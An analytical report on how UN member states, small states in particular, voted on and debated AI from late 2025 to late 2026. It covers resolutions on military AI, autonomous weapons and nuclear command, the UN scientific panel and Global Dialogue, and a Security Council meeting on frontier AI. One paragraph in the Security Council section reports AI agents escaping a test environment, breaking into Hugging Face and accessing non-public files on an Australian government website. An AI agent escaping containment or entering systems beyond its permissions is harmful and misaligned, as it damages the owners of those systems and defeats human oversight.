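On 1 December 2025 the plenary voted on three AI texts that the First Committee had approved a few weeks earlier.

| Text | What the Assembly did | Result | Voted no | Non-voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Called informal talks in Geneva in 2026 | 167-5-5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 16 |
| Autonomous weapons | Asked CCW members to complete elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" | 164-6-7 | The same five and Belarus | 16 |
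| AI in nuclear command | Demanded that humans keep control | 118-9-44 | The same five, Argentina, the Central African Republic, France and the United Kingdom | 22 |

The Netherlands and South Korea, which wrote the military AI text, asked for very little. The main new element was three days of informal talks. The Dutch delegate told the committee that some governments were still working out their national policies, so the sponsors proposed to go step by step and did "not presume a fixed endpoint". Half of the 64 sponsors were small states. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained in the plenary. Of these, only Belarus and Nicaragua are small.

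The resolution on autonomous weapons went further because it pointed towards treaty negotiations, yet it received only three fewer yes votes. Belarus was the only small state to vote no, and Nicaragua was the only one to abstain. The UN reported that the other abstentions came from Argentina, China, Iran, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

Mexico's text on nuclear command received 46 fewer yes votes than the one on autonomous weapons. Most of the states that dropped away abstained.

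Accounts of the committee stage disagree on the vote count for the military AI text and the date of the nuclear vote. The official record, the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), gives 163 votes for the military AI text, 5 against and 5 abstentions, and dates the nuclear vote to 31 October. Reaching Critical Will also gives 163 yes votes, but the Arms Control Association gives 166 and dates the nuclear vote to 6 November.

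### Nuclear alliances and the third vote

Support fell as the wording became firmer, and many small states may support AI resolutions only when the wording is soft. The subject may also have reduced support, because the text on nuclear command was the only one of the three about nuclear weapons, and many governments rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence. The committee's roll call, which has the same number of abstentions as the plenary vote, can help to separate the two explanations.

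| Position on AI in nuclear command, committee | Small states |
|---|---|
| Abstained, in NATO (16) | Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| Abstained, outside NATO (9) | Belarus, Bhutan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Fiji, Georgia, Marshall Islands, Monaco, Mongolia, Serbia |
| Non-voting (18) | Armenia, Central African Republic, Comoros, Dominica, Eswatini, Grenada, Lesotho, Micronesia, Nauru, Nicaragua, Palau, Republic of the Congo, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Samoa, São Tomé and Príncipe, Seychelles, Tonga, Turkmenistan |

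About 55 small states voted yes and, at this stage, none voted no. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained, whatever their size. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear weapons, also abstained, as did Belarus, which relies on Russian ones, and the nuclear-armed states China, India and Pakistan. These countries account for 35 of the 44 abstentions. Only nine European states voted yes (Andorra, Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Moldova, San Marino and Switzerland), all of them small and outside NATO.

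The other votes of these 44 states support the same conclusion. On military AI, 43 voted yes in committee and Belarus abstained. On autonomous weapons, 34 voted to keep the paragraph that mentions future negotiations, which is as close as any of the three texts came to binding law. Most were therefore willing to support firm wording on AI. But on a broader resolution about nuclear disarmament commitments, which had nothing to do with AI, 33 voted no in committee and 8 abstained. Only Belarus, Bhutan and Mongolia voted yes.

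The ten elected members of the Council split the same way. In committee, all ten voted for the texts on military AI and autonomous weapons. On the nuclear command text, Algeria, Guyana, Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia voted yes, while Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Slovenia and South Korea abstained. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, and the other four abstainers are American allies.

Alliances do not explain every vote. Australia relies on American nuclear weapons and voted yes. Belgium, Canada and Japan voted to keep one of the text's disputed paragraphs before abstaining on the whole, so they objected to only part of it. Bhutan and Mongolia did not vote yes, although neither belongs to a nuclear alliance. Still, the 118 yes votes are a poor estimate of support for limits on AI, since most of the governments that did not vote yes had a nuclear policy to protect. The result is more useful as a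 warning that small allies that now vote for AI resolutions would have a similar reason to abstain if the United States came to treat its frontier AI models, like its nuclear weapons, as something its allies' security depends on.

Some states may also have chosen not to vote. Of the 26 states with no recorded vote on nuclear command, 11 voted at the same committee meeting on a resolution about help for people harmed by nuclear weapons. Eight of them are small: Armenia, Micronesia, Nauru, Nicaragua, Palau, the Republic of the Congo, Samoa and Turkmenistan. Micronesia and Palau, like the Marshall Islands, have agreements that make the United States responsible for their defence, and not voting spared them from choosing between the United States and their Pacific neighbours. However, the record would be the same if a delegate had left the room for an hour.

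### What small states said

Switzerland gave the fullest explanation of any small state on the nuclear text, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It voted yes because the resolution raised legitimate concerns and because Mexico had made it more focused and balanced during the consultations. It still found the text vague about what human control means for nuclear weapons and what should happen next, and thought it could have covered more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It abstained on a paragraph about malfunction, exploitation and intrusion, which it thought mixed up general digital risks with those specific to AI. Switzerland also abstained that year on the resolution supporting the nuclear ban treaty, so its yes vote on Mexico's text did not reflect blanket support for disarmament resolutions.

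New Zealand welcomed the resolution and thanked Mexico in two sentences at the end of a long statement about another text. Among the larger states that voted yes, Zimbabwe said that its vote did not condone any use of nuclear weapons, and that computers should never be able to decide on a launch. Egypt regretted the changes that had pleased Switzerland. It said that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-armed states "still elected to turn their back". The concessions helped win over Switzerland, a cautious small state, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution.

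Two abstaining states gave reasons that concerned AI. Japan wanted a better balance between the technology's risks and its opportunities. India said that AI might improve nuclear command, that states had no shared understanding of some of the concepts, and that a whole technology should not be stigmatised. Both governments voted for the broader military AI resolution six days later, though their objections may be sincere.

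None of the 25 small states that abstained on nuclear command appears in Reaching Critical Will's list of explanations. Allies of the United States may have had little to gain from explaining their votes. To do so honestly, they would have had to say either that they opposed human control of nuclear weapons, which few governments would want to say, or that they did not want to embarrass an ally. Liberia, which was about to join the Council, abstained on both of the text's disputed paragraphs and then voted for the text as a whole. Liberia and Austria were the only clearly small states that individually explained their votes on autonomous weapons.

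Belarus did explain its abstention on military AI, saying that the text lacked clear definitions and that the subject belonged in the CCW's expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission. It had abstained in 2024 for the same reasons, and such consistency is one sign of a principled abstention. But Belarus is also Russia's closest ally, and Russia too wanted to send the subject to the Disarmament Commission, so Belarus could equally have been following Russia.

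### Why the United States changed its vote

In 2025 the United States voted against the resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, after voting for resolutions on both subjects in 2024. It told the committee that the military AI text risked starting down a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The Arms Control Association links this position to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI and to the technology industry's view that even mild international controls are a threat.

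The change of administration in January 2025 explains the American vote better than the change in the text does. The 2025 version added a paragraph on the talks in Geneva, and the United States, Argentina and Russia voted against it. But the United States also cast the only vote against two paragraphs on the law that applies to military AI, which Russia identified in its explanation as the ones that bring in human rights law. In 2024, the United States had voted in favour when the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI.

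Human rights law does not seem to have been the main problem. That same afternoon, the United States voted to keep a paragraph affirming that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. It opposed three paragraphs about process in the same text: one that mentioned the 2025 talks in New York, one about future negotiations and one that kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda. It was the only state to vote against the paragraph on the New York talks, although it had voted for the resolution that set them up. Russia describes these paragraphs in the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025).

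Russia voted with the United States on all three texts, but for nearly opposite reasons. The two governments agreed only that the Assembly should not take the subject further. Russia said the military AI resolution exaggerated the risks and promoted an exclusively Western approach built on the idea of "responsible use". The United States had promoted responsible military use of AI a year earlier through its own political declaration.

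Few American allies followed the United States. Britain and France voted for the first two texts and against only the one on nuclear command. None of the other 29 NATO members voted against any of the three. Poland and Türkiye abstained on autonomous weapons, as they had in 2024, when the United States voted in favour.

### Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic

Three states without nuclear weapons voted no with the United States on the nuclear command resolution. Only one, the Central African Republic, is small. None of the three is on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes on the AI texts, so the only evidence of their motives is their other votes.

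Argentina's votes fit its general alignment with Washington under President Javier Milei. On the same morning, Argentina, Israel and the United States cast the only three votes against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. On military AI, Argentina voted with the United States against the paragraph on the Geneva talks but only abstained on the text as a whole.

Burundi's votes are harder to explain. In committee it voted against the text on nuclear command and both of its disputed paragraphs, then against the text on military AI, so a voting error is unlikely. It abstained on autonomous weapons in committee and voted no in the plenary. But it did not generally vote with the United States. It supported both resolutions on nuclear weapons in the Middle East that the United States opposed, and the broad nuclear disarmament resolution that both the United States and Russia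 rejected. Its opposition seems to have been specific to AI, or to whoever was handling these texts in its mission.

The Central African Republic had no recorded vote on any of the three texts in committee, then voted no on the nuclear command text in the plenary. Its government has relied on Russian fighters for protection since 2018, and Russia also voted no. But the country did not join Russia in voting against the other two AI texts, and in committee it had supported the nuclear disarmament resolution that Russia opposed. Russian influence is possible, but a mistake or a delegate acting without instructions would explain a single unexpected vote just as well.

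### Agreement scores from three votes

The table below shows the simple agreement score, which counts an abstention as halfway between yes and no. For the nuclear text, the table uses the committee's roll call to identify which states abstained or voted yes.

| States | Military AI | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear command | Agreement with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia | No | No | No | 1.00 |
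| Argentina | Abstain | Abstain | No | 0.67 |
| Belarus | Abstain | No | Abstain | 0.67 |
| France, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | 0.33 |
| Denmark and the other 15 small NATO members | Yes | Yes | Abstain | 0.17 |
| New Zealand, Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.00 |

By this measure, North Korea and Russia agreed fully with the United States, while Denmark, a treaty ally, barely agreed with it. Argentina, which is close to Washington, and Belarus, which is close to Moscow, get the same score.

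Three votes are also too few to separate a general alignment from a view on one subject. In committee, Burundi voted yes and the United States no on at least five other texts: the two on the Middle East, one on an arms race in outer space, one on nuclear disarmament commitments and one on the report of the Disarmament Commission. Adding those five votes lowers Burundi's score from 1.00 to 0.38. Argentina's falls only from 0.67 to 0.56, which puts it above Burundi. A different choice of five votes would give different scores. With three votes, a single switch from yes to no moves a score by a third.

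### Who moved on autonomous weapons

The resolutions on autonomous weapons offer the best comparison between years because the subject stayed the same while the United States changed sides. Yes votes fell only from 166 to 164, but some states joined the yes side while others left it.

| States | Plenary, 2024 | Plenary, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No |
| Israel | Abstain | No |
| Burundi | Yes or non-voting | No |
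| Argentina | Yes or non-voting | Abstain |
| Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania | Abstain | Yes |
| Syria, Ukraine | Abstain | Yes or non-voting |
| China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Abstain | Abstain |
| Belarus, North Korea, Russia | No | No |

The 2025 entry for each of the six states that moved to yes is based on its committee vote. None of the six voted no or abstained in the plenary.

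No small state went from yes to no or to an abstention when the United States did. Estonia, Fiji, Latvia and Lithuania, which had abstained in 2024, voted yes, leaving Belarus and Nicaragua as the only small states recorded as voting no or abstaining. Small states could evidently vote in large numbers against a clearly stated American position on AI, at least on a recommendation that required nothing of them. The votes are weaker evidence of how they would respond to a determined campaign like the one Washington ran over the Cuban embargo.

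The choice of forum probably helped win over some of the abstainers. The 2024 resolution had set up new talks in New York, whereas the 2025 one left the drafting to the CCW, where any party can block a result. India thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. Israel moved towards voting no partly because of the same wording. Its delegate objected that the text prejudged the outcome by implying that the expert group's work would lead to a legal framework.

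Latvia and Lithuania shifted less than their final votes suggest. In committee, they and Romania abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations and on the one that recalled the New York talks, then voted for the whole text. Estonia voted for every disputed paragraph. Poland voted for the paragraph on negotiations but abstained on keeping the subject on the Assembly's agenda and on the whole resolution, which suggests that it objected more to the Assembly's involvement than to the prospect of a treaty. These governments had similar reasons to fear Russia in both years, so the change of forum explains their shifts better than any change in the threat.

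China abstained again, but its delegate said that states should negotiate a legally binding instrument after agreeing on what defines a lethal autonomous weapon. China objected that the resolution left out lethality and so covered too many systems.

The number of non-voting states rose from 9 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. If the six states that moved to yes in committee also voted yes in the plenary, at least five supporters from 2024 must have missed the 2025 vote. Two of the resolution's co-sponsors, Cabo Verde and Tonga, have no recorded vote on it in committee. Grenada, Eswatini and the Central African Republic missed the committee vote for the second year in a row.

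## August 2025 to August 2026: the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly deals with civilian AI separately from weapons. On 26 August 2025 it created, without a vote, a 40-member scientific panel on civilian AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. World leaders had promised both in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. It lost by 117 votes to 2, but 72 states, more than a third of the membership, had no recorded vote.

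### What the resolution of August 2025 set up

Costa Rica, a small state, led the negotiations together with Spain. The Assembly's president appointed their ambassadors, Maritza Chan and Héctor Gómez, to the task in November 2024, as Spain's Foreign Ministry reported in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The text they negotiated was much weaker than the Arms Trade Treaty, which Costa Rica had introduced in the Assembly in 2013, or the nuclear ban treaty, whose negotiations a Costa Rican diplomat had chaired in 2017.

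The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets three-year terms for the panel's members, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they publish a report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. The Secretary-General nominates 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

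The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and other interested groups for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary.

One co-chair of the panel and one co-chair of each Dialogue must come from a developing country. For the panel, the Secretary-General must also weigh geographical balance and consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. But the resolution reserves none of the panel's 40 seats for small states. AP reported that the United States and China each have two members, the most the rules allow, so at least 155 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on the panel.

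Every small state gets the panel's report. Guterres argued that independent scientific advice would let all countries take part on an equal footing, whatever their technical capacity. This matters most to governments with no AI researchers. Attending the Dialogue should also be fairly cheap, because it is held alongside UN conferences that many diplomats already attend. The Assembly encouraged donors to pay travel costs for participants from developing countries.

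The gains on capacity building, meaning help with skills, computing power and access to AI, were small. Guyana and Sierra Leone had asked the Security Council in December 2024 for a global AI fund, but the resolution does not create one. It encourages UN agencies to consider the work of the panel and the Dialogue in their existing programmes, within existing resources. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the Assembly that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, above all robust capacity building, according to the UN. The European Union, which had pressed for the panel's scientific independence and for a Dialogue open to more than governments, sounded happier with the result.

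The resolution confines both bodies to non-military AI, so the panel may not assess the weapons and nuclear command systems that the Assembly voted on that December. Frontier AI is within their mandate, and the Dialogue's topics include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which is listed first, and human oversight. But neither body can set a standard, inspect a company or open negotiations, and both have far less power than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Guterres had cited as a model in 2023. Russia rejected supranational oversight of AI that same year, and the United States took a similar position in September 2025, so a resolution creating a stronger body would almost certainly not have been adopted without a vote.

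### The vote on the panel's members

The Assembly took up the list of 40 names for the panel on 12 February 2026. It had just appointed two people, one of them an American, to a UN oversight body without a vote, and it could have appointed the panel the same way, but the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). AP reported that the United States also would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it considered the selection of the members "non-transparent".

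The United States objected to the panel's existence only after letting the AI resolution that created it pass in August 2025. At that same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. The same administration was in office when it later objected to the panel, so either its position had hardened or it had decided that the panel was now worth opposing publicly.

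The complaint about selection has some merit. Guterres said that two UN offices and the UN's telecommunications agency had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, but the resolution requires only published criteria and an open call, and does not oblige the Secretary-General to explain why one candidate made the list and another did not. A more open procedure would probably not have won American support, though, because the American delegate also said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

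Paraguay, a small state of under seven million people, cast the only other no vote. The United Nations summary records no statement from it. Two months earlier, Paraguay had not opposed any of the three military AI resolutions that the United States voted against, so it is unlikely to have a settled objection to international action on AI. The UN reported that Paraguay had joined the United States in a small minority against a Palestinian text that December, so its vote on the panel looks more like general alignment with Washington. Paraguay also broke with the Group of 77, its own bloc, which endorsed the list.

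Tunisia, with about twelve million people, abstained, and the summary records no explanation from it either. Ukraine also abstained. It supported the panel and had backed a joint statement welcoming it, but had "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine said he had close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, and so a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding its support from the other 39 experts. An agreement score would count this abstention as half agreement with the United States, although the two countries disagreed on whether the panel should exist.

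Most speakers regretted the vote or ignored it. Uruguay, a small state, backed the list in the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) and regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". Mexico regretted that the request covered the whole list. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, said AI required governance that no state could build alone. Cyprus, another small state, welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and fifteen other countries. One of the fifteen was Israel, which had voted with the United States on all three military AI texts in December. Britain voted yes but asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

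### The 72 states with no recorded vote

Of the 193 members, 121 cast recorded votes and 72 did not. The United Nations summary lists the two that voted against and the two that abstained, but not the 72.

The joint statements help identify the countries that did not vote. Cyprus spoke for 42 states, of which only Ukraine abstained. If the other 41 all voted yes, the remaining 76 of the 117 yes votes came from other countries. In that case, leaving out the United States, Paraguay and Tunisia, 76 of the other 148 countries voted yes and 72 did not vote. Most of the 148 belong to the Group of 77, so close to half of these countries had no recorded vote on a list their own group had just endorsed.

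About half of the 148 states are small. If small states were no more likely than others to miss the vote, about 36 of the 72 that missed it were small. The true number is probably higher, because small states made up 18 of the 26 that did not vote in committee on AI in nuclear command. The same share of the 72 would be about 50.

Differences in procedure may explain part of the contrast with December 2025, when only 16 to 22 states did not vote on the AI texts. Those texts came from the First Committee, where delegations had already voted on them a few weeks earlier, and the plenary dealt with them in a batch of more than sixty. Texts that go straight to the plenary often attract far fewer votes, according to official UN vote counts.

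| Plenary vote | Date | Result | Non-voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the scientific panel | 12 February 2026 | 117-2-2 | 72 |
| International day for Indigenous women | 26 November 2025 | 123-3-2 | 65 |
| Cooperation with former Soviet states | 26 August 2025 | 114-1-19 | 59 |
| Report of the International Criminal Court | 11 November 2025 | 94-10-34 | 55 |
| Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 14 November 2025 | 146-2-1 | 44 |
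| Palestinian participation in the session | 19 September 2025 | 145-5-6 | 37 |
| US embargo on Cuba | 29 October 2025 | 165-7-12 | 9 |

Excluding the Cuba vote, which is well attended every year, the comparison votes had an average of 52 non-voting states across the other five. On that basis, ordinary poor attendance would account for about 50 of the 72, and roughly 20 would need some further explanation. This estimate is rough because some states may have skipped the comparison votes to avoid a quarrel too, since the United States alone opposed the text on cooperation with former Soviet states.

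Short notice probably explains part of the excess. Missions knew the appointment was coming because the Assembly had put it on the agenda on 18 December 2025, according to a United Nations transcript. But Guterres submitted the names only on 4 February, as CGTN (2026) reported, which left eight days to get instructions from home. Delegations may have learned even later that anyone would ask for a vote, but the Group of 77's written statement already mentioned the vote, so some must have had a little warning.

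A small mission had few reasons to attend the meeting. It began at 3 p.m., lasted 41 minutes and dealt only with appointments and unpaid dues, according to the United Nations' *Assemblée générale* (2026). A mission of four or five diplomats that expected two uncontested appointments could reasonably have sent them all elsewhere.

Unpaid dues account for very few of the 72. In mid-January, nine states owed enough in dues to lose their vote, up from four in September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Tackle Injustice, Impunity Head On* and *Letter dated 3 September 2025* (2025). By 12 February, Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Togo had paid enough to vote again. If all three were among the nine, at most six remained, a twelfth of the 72.

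Some governments may have stayed away to avoid a clash with Washington without upsetting the Group of 77. But small states had publicly voted against the American position on AI in large numbers in December. They also took part in the October 2025 vote on Cuba, a much sharper dispute with the United States, in which only nine states did not vote. Neither AP nor the UN reported an American campaign to keep states away from the vote on the panel.

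The panel was the only item at the meeting on which the Assembly took a recorded vote, so other votes that day cannot show whether an absent state was avoiding this one. A few of the 72 absent states may well have been avoiding a choice, but low attendance at a minor meeting better explains most of the absences. It would be wrong to count these states as opponents of the panel or as neutral between Washington and the rest.

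### The panel's work and the first Dialogue

The panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, who had spoken in support of red lines on AI in the Security Council in September 2025. When they briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, India urged the panel to keep strictly to its mandate, give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks, and avoid "political negotiation or policy prescription" (Parvathaneni 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). Resistance to a more assertive panel therefore comes from a large country that supports the panel, as well as from Washington. A small state that wanted limits on frontier AI could cite the panel's findings, but it could not count on the panel to recommend such limits.

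Two small states, El Salvador and Estonia, became co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue. The UN General Assembly had scheduled it for Geneva in 2026, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit in July. The co-chairs could decide which subjects received the most time and how the summary described disagreements. This gave two countries with a combined population of under eight million more influence over the agenda than any permanent member of the Security Council. El Salvador told the Assembly in February that the co-chairs wanted to coordinate closely with the panel.

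The meeting's format did not allow a binding result. The resolution required only one document from it, a summary by the co-chairs that other governments do not vote on. A delegation in Geneva could ask for a treaty on frontier AI, but it could obtain at most a mention in the summary.

The Group of 77's statement in February is the best guide to what most small developing states wanted from the two bodies. The group asked for affordable financing, technology transfer, access to data and training, and for the panel's findings to inform the Dialogue. It also called for "comprehensive international frameworks", which could in principle be binding, but their stated purpose was to fully include developing countries in AI governance while respecting national sovereignty. The group did not ask for limits on AI systems. For many of these governments, being left out of AI is a more immediate worry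 than its most dangerous uses, and a binding limit would have to come with measures on access to win their enthusiasm.

The resolution contains one step towards a negotiated text. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Small states that want the UN to discuss limits on frontier AI can try to have them included in those priorities. The United States can try to keep them out, or try to end both bodies. But it would need a majority in the Assembly, and in February only Paraguay voted with it.

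### Tajikistan and the rewards of a mild text

A government can also gain standing on AI by sponsoring a resolution that hardly anyone has reason to oppose. On 31 August 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution, initiated by Tajikistan, that makes 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence from 2027. The date marks the 1955 proposal for a research project at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name. Tajikistan's population recently passed ten million, which puts it just outside the definition of a small state, but like many small states it has few AI companies and little influence over those elsewhere.

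The resolution followed an earlier Tajik text on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026). The new resolution invites several UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and a technology bank for the poorest countries, to support training programmes and help mark the day. It creates no duty for governments or companies. Its title repeats the wording of the resolution that the United States drafted in 2024, so Washington would have found it awkward to attack.

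For this modest effort, Tajikistan will be mentioned every August when the UN marks the day, and its diplomats gain contacts in the agencies that run training programmes and experience in leading a resolution. There is also a benefit at home, as International Diplomat credits the initiative to President Emomali Rahmon by name and calls the resolution a significant contribution to the global dialogue on AI. It is unclear whether the agencies will provide much support, since the first observance is not until 2027.

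Even a mild text can go to a recorded vote, as in November 2025, when three states voted against the international day for Indigenous women. But sponsoring firmer wording is riskier. In 2026, the United States asked other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw its climate resolution. Tajikistan's text did not press any great power to change anything, so sponsoring it gives almost no indication of how Tajikistan would vote on a binding limit.

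## September to November 2026: frontier AI before the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of frontier AI, including the risk that people lose control of it. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting at ministerial level during the General Assembly's opening week. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

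By then governments could cite specific incidents. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Indian Express, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Countries that build no frontier models, including nearly all small states, can evidently be harmed by them.

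### The briefers and the permanent members

Four outside speakers briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for governments to require licenses for frontier AI. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, arguing that AI companies could slow down if they chose (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

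The three company heads asked mainly for common standards and more openness, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted agreed ways to measure models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common tests, systems to verify that states keep their promises, and agreements narrow enough for every country to support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, and argued for more open-source AI so that a few companies or countries do not hold all the power.

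Governments could meet many of these requests through voluntary standards. Licensing and the weapons ban would need law.

The United States rejected international controls, as it had a year earlier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that AI's fast progress was "not a reason to pause its further development", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices so countries could build expertise at home. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their lead, and said that forcing countries to choose one side's technology held back smaller nations in particular.

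Russia's delegate, Alexander Lepkin, agreed that people must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide on its own controls. He added that any international dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. In the same report, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). France went further than Britain, because principles and standards can be voluntary, but in these accounts Barrot did not ask the Council itself to impose anything.

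### The elected members

The reports by Xinhua, dpa-AFX and Hürriyet Daily News (2026) quote the briefers and the permanent members but none of the ten elected members. National media, other speeches that autumn and earlier votes are better evidence of the elected members' positions. Five of the ten are small states: Bahrain, Denmark, Latvia, Liberia and Panama.

| Elected members | What they have supported | Type of position |
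|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | A treaty on the development of AI | Binding rules |
| Panama | An international framework for developing and deploying AI | Rules, binding or voluntary |
| Pakistan | Regulation agreed in forums open to all states, with no barriers to access | Rules, binding or voluntary, and capacity building |
| Somalia | Protection from "digital colonialism" | Mainly access and capacity |
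| Denmark, Greece, Latvia | More attention to AI and technology in the Council | No clear position on limits |
| Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia | Related texts only | No clear position on limits |

Bahrain has made the clearest request for binding law. Its crown prince and prime minister, Salman bin Hamad Al Khalifa, asked the General Assembly in 2024 for a treaty to regulate the development of AI. According to the Emirates News Agency, Foreign Minister Abdullatif Al Zayani pressed for that treaty again on 28 October 2026, at an online meeting about a Finnish and Norwegian initiative on oversight of advanced models. Al Zayani said Bahrain regarded the risks of these models as a matter of international peace and security, which is the Security Council's responsibility. He also wanted every country to help set the standards and assess the models.

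Bahrain's reasons come partly from war. Its ambassador told the Council in November that Iranian missiles and drones had targeted the country's industry, energy plants and digital infrastructure since 28 February, the Bahraini newspaper Akhbar Al-Khaleej reported. Al Zayani had warned that armed groups were using AI models to write missile-guidance software, and the ambassador called for suppliers to be held accountable for passing such technology to armed groups in breach of Council resolutions. This concern is narrower than loss of control, and governments could address much of it with export rules.

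Bahrain's position is more informative than most because of its timing. Bahrain risked little by asking for a treaty in 2024, when the United States still supported the Assembly's AI resolutions. It repeated the request in October and November 2026, after President Trump had told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But Bahrain also hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and asking for a treaty in general terms is easier than voting for a text that Washington opposes.

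Pakistan, which is not a small state, gave the fullest statement of any elected member. Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar said, as paraphrased in Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), that people must stay in control of how AI systems are built and must limit "the speed and nature of their future capabilities". Taken literally, this supports a limit on frontier AI. Dar then warned that attempts to control the pace of frontier AI could become "a new form of gatekeeping" if a few countries set the pace and held others back. He wanted all these questions settled in UN forums with universal membership, and noted that Pakistan was a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative.

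Pakistan might support a limit that also restrained the leading companies and gave developing countries access, and might oppose one that preserved the present ranking. Its preference for universal forums is also consistent with its objections to resolution 1540, though it voted for that resolution.

In 2025, Panama asked the Council for a regulatory framework covering both AI development and deployment. In early September 2026, its foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, called for international governance of AI based on safety, human rights and human oversight, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Canciller de Panamá pide una nueva arquitectura de gobernanza mundial* (2026). Later that month, he stressed to the UN that new technology could help with early warning, protecting civilians and monitoring ceasefires, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Canciller Martínez-Acha* (2026). Panama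 has not said whether its framework should be binding.

President José Raúl Mulino described Panama's term on the Council as a defence of principles rather than a choice of sides, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Mulino exige mayor presencia para América Latina y eleva agenda global*. He added that international law matters especially to small states because their existence depends on it. That argument could lead Panama to vote for a binding AI rule against American wishes, or equally to insist that such a rule come from a treaty that states are free to join.

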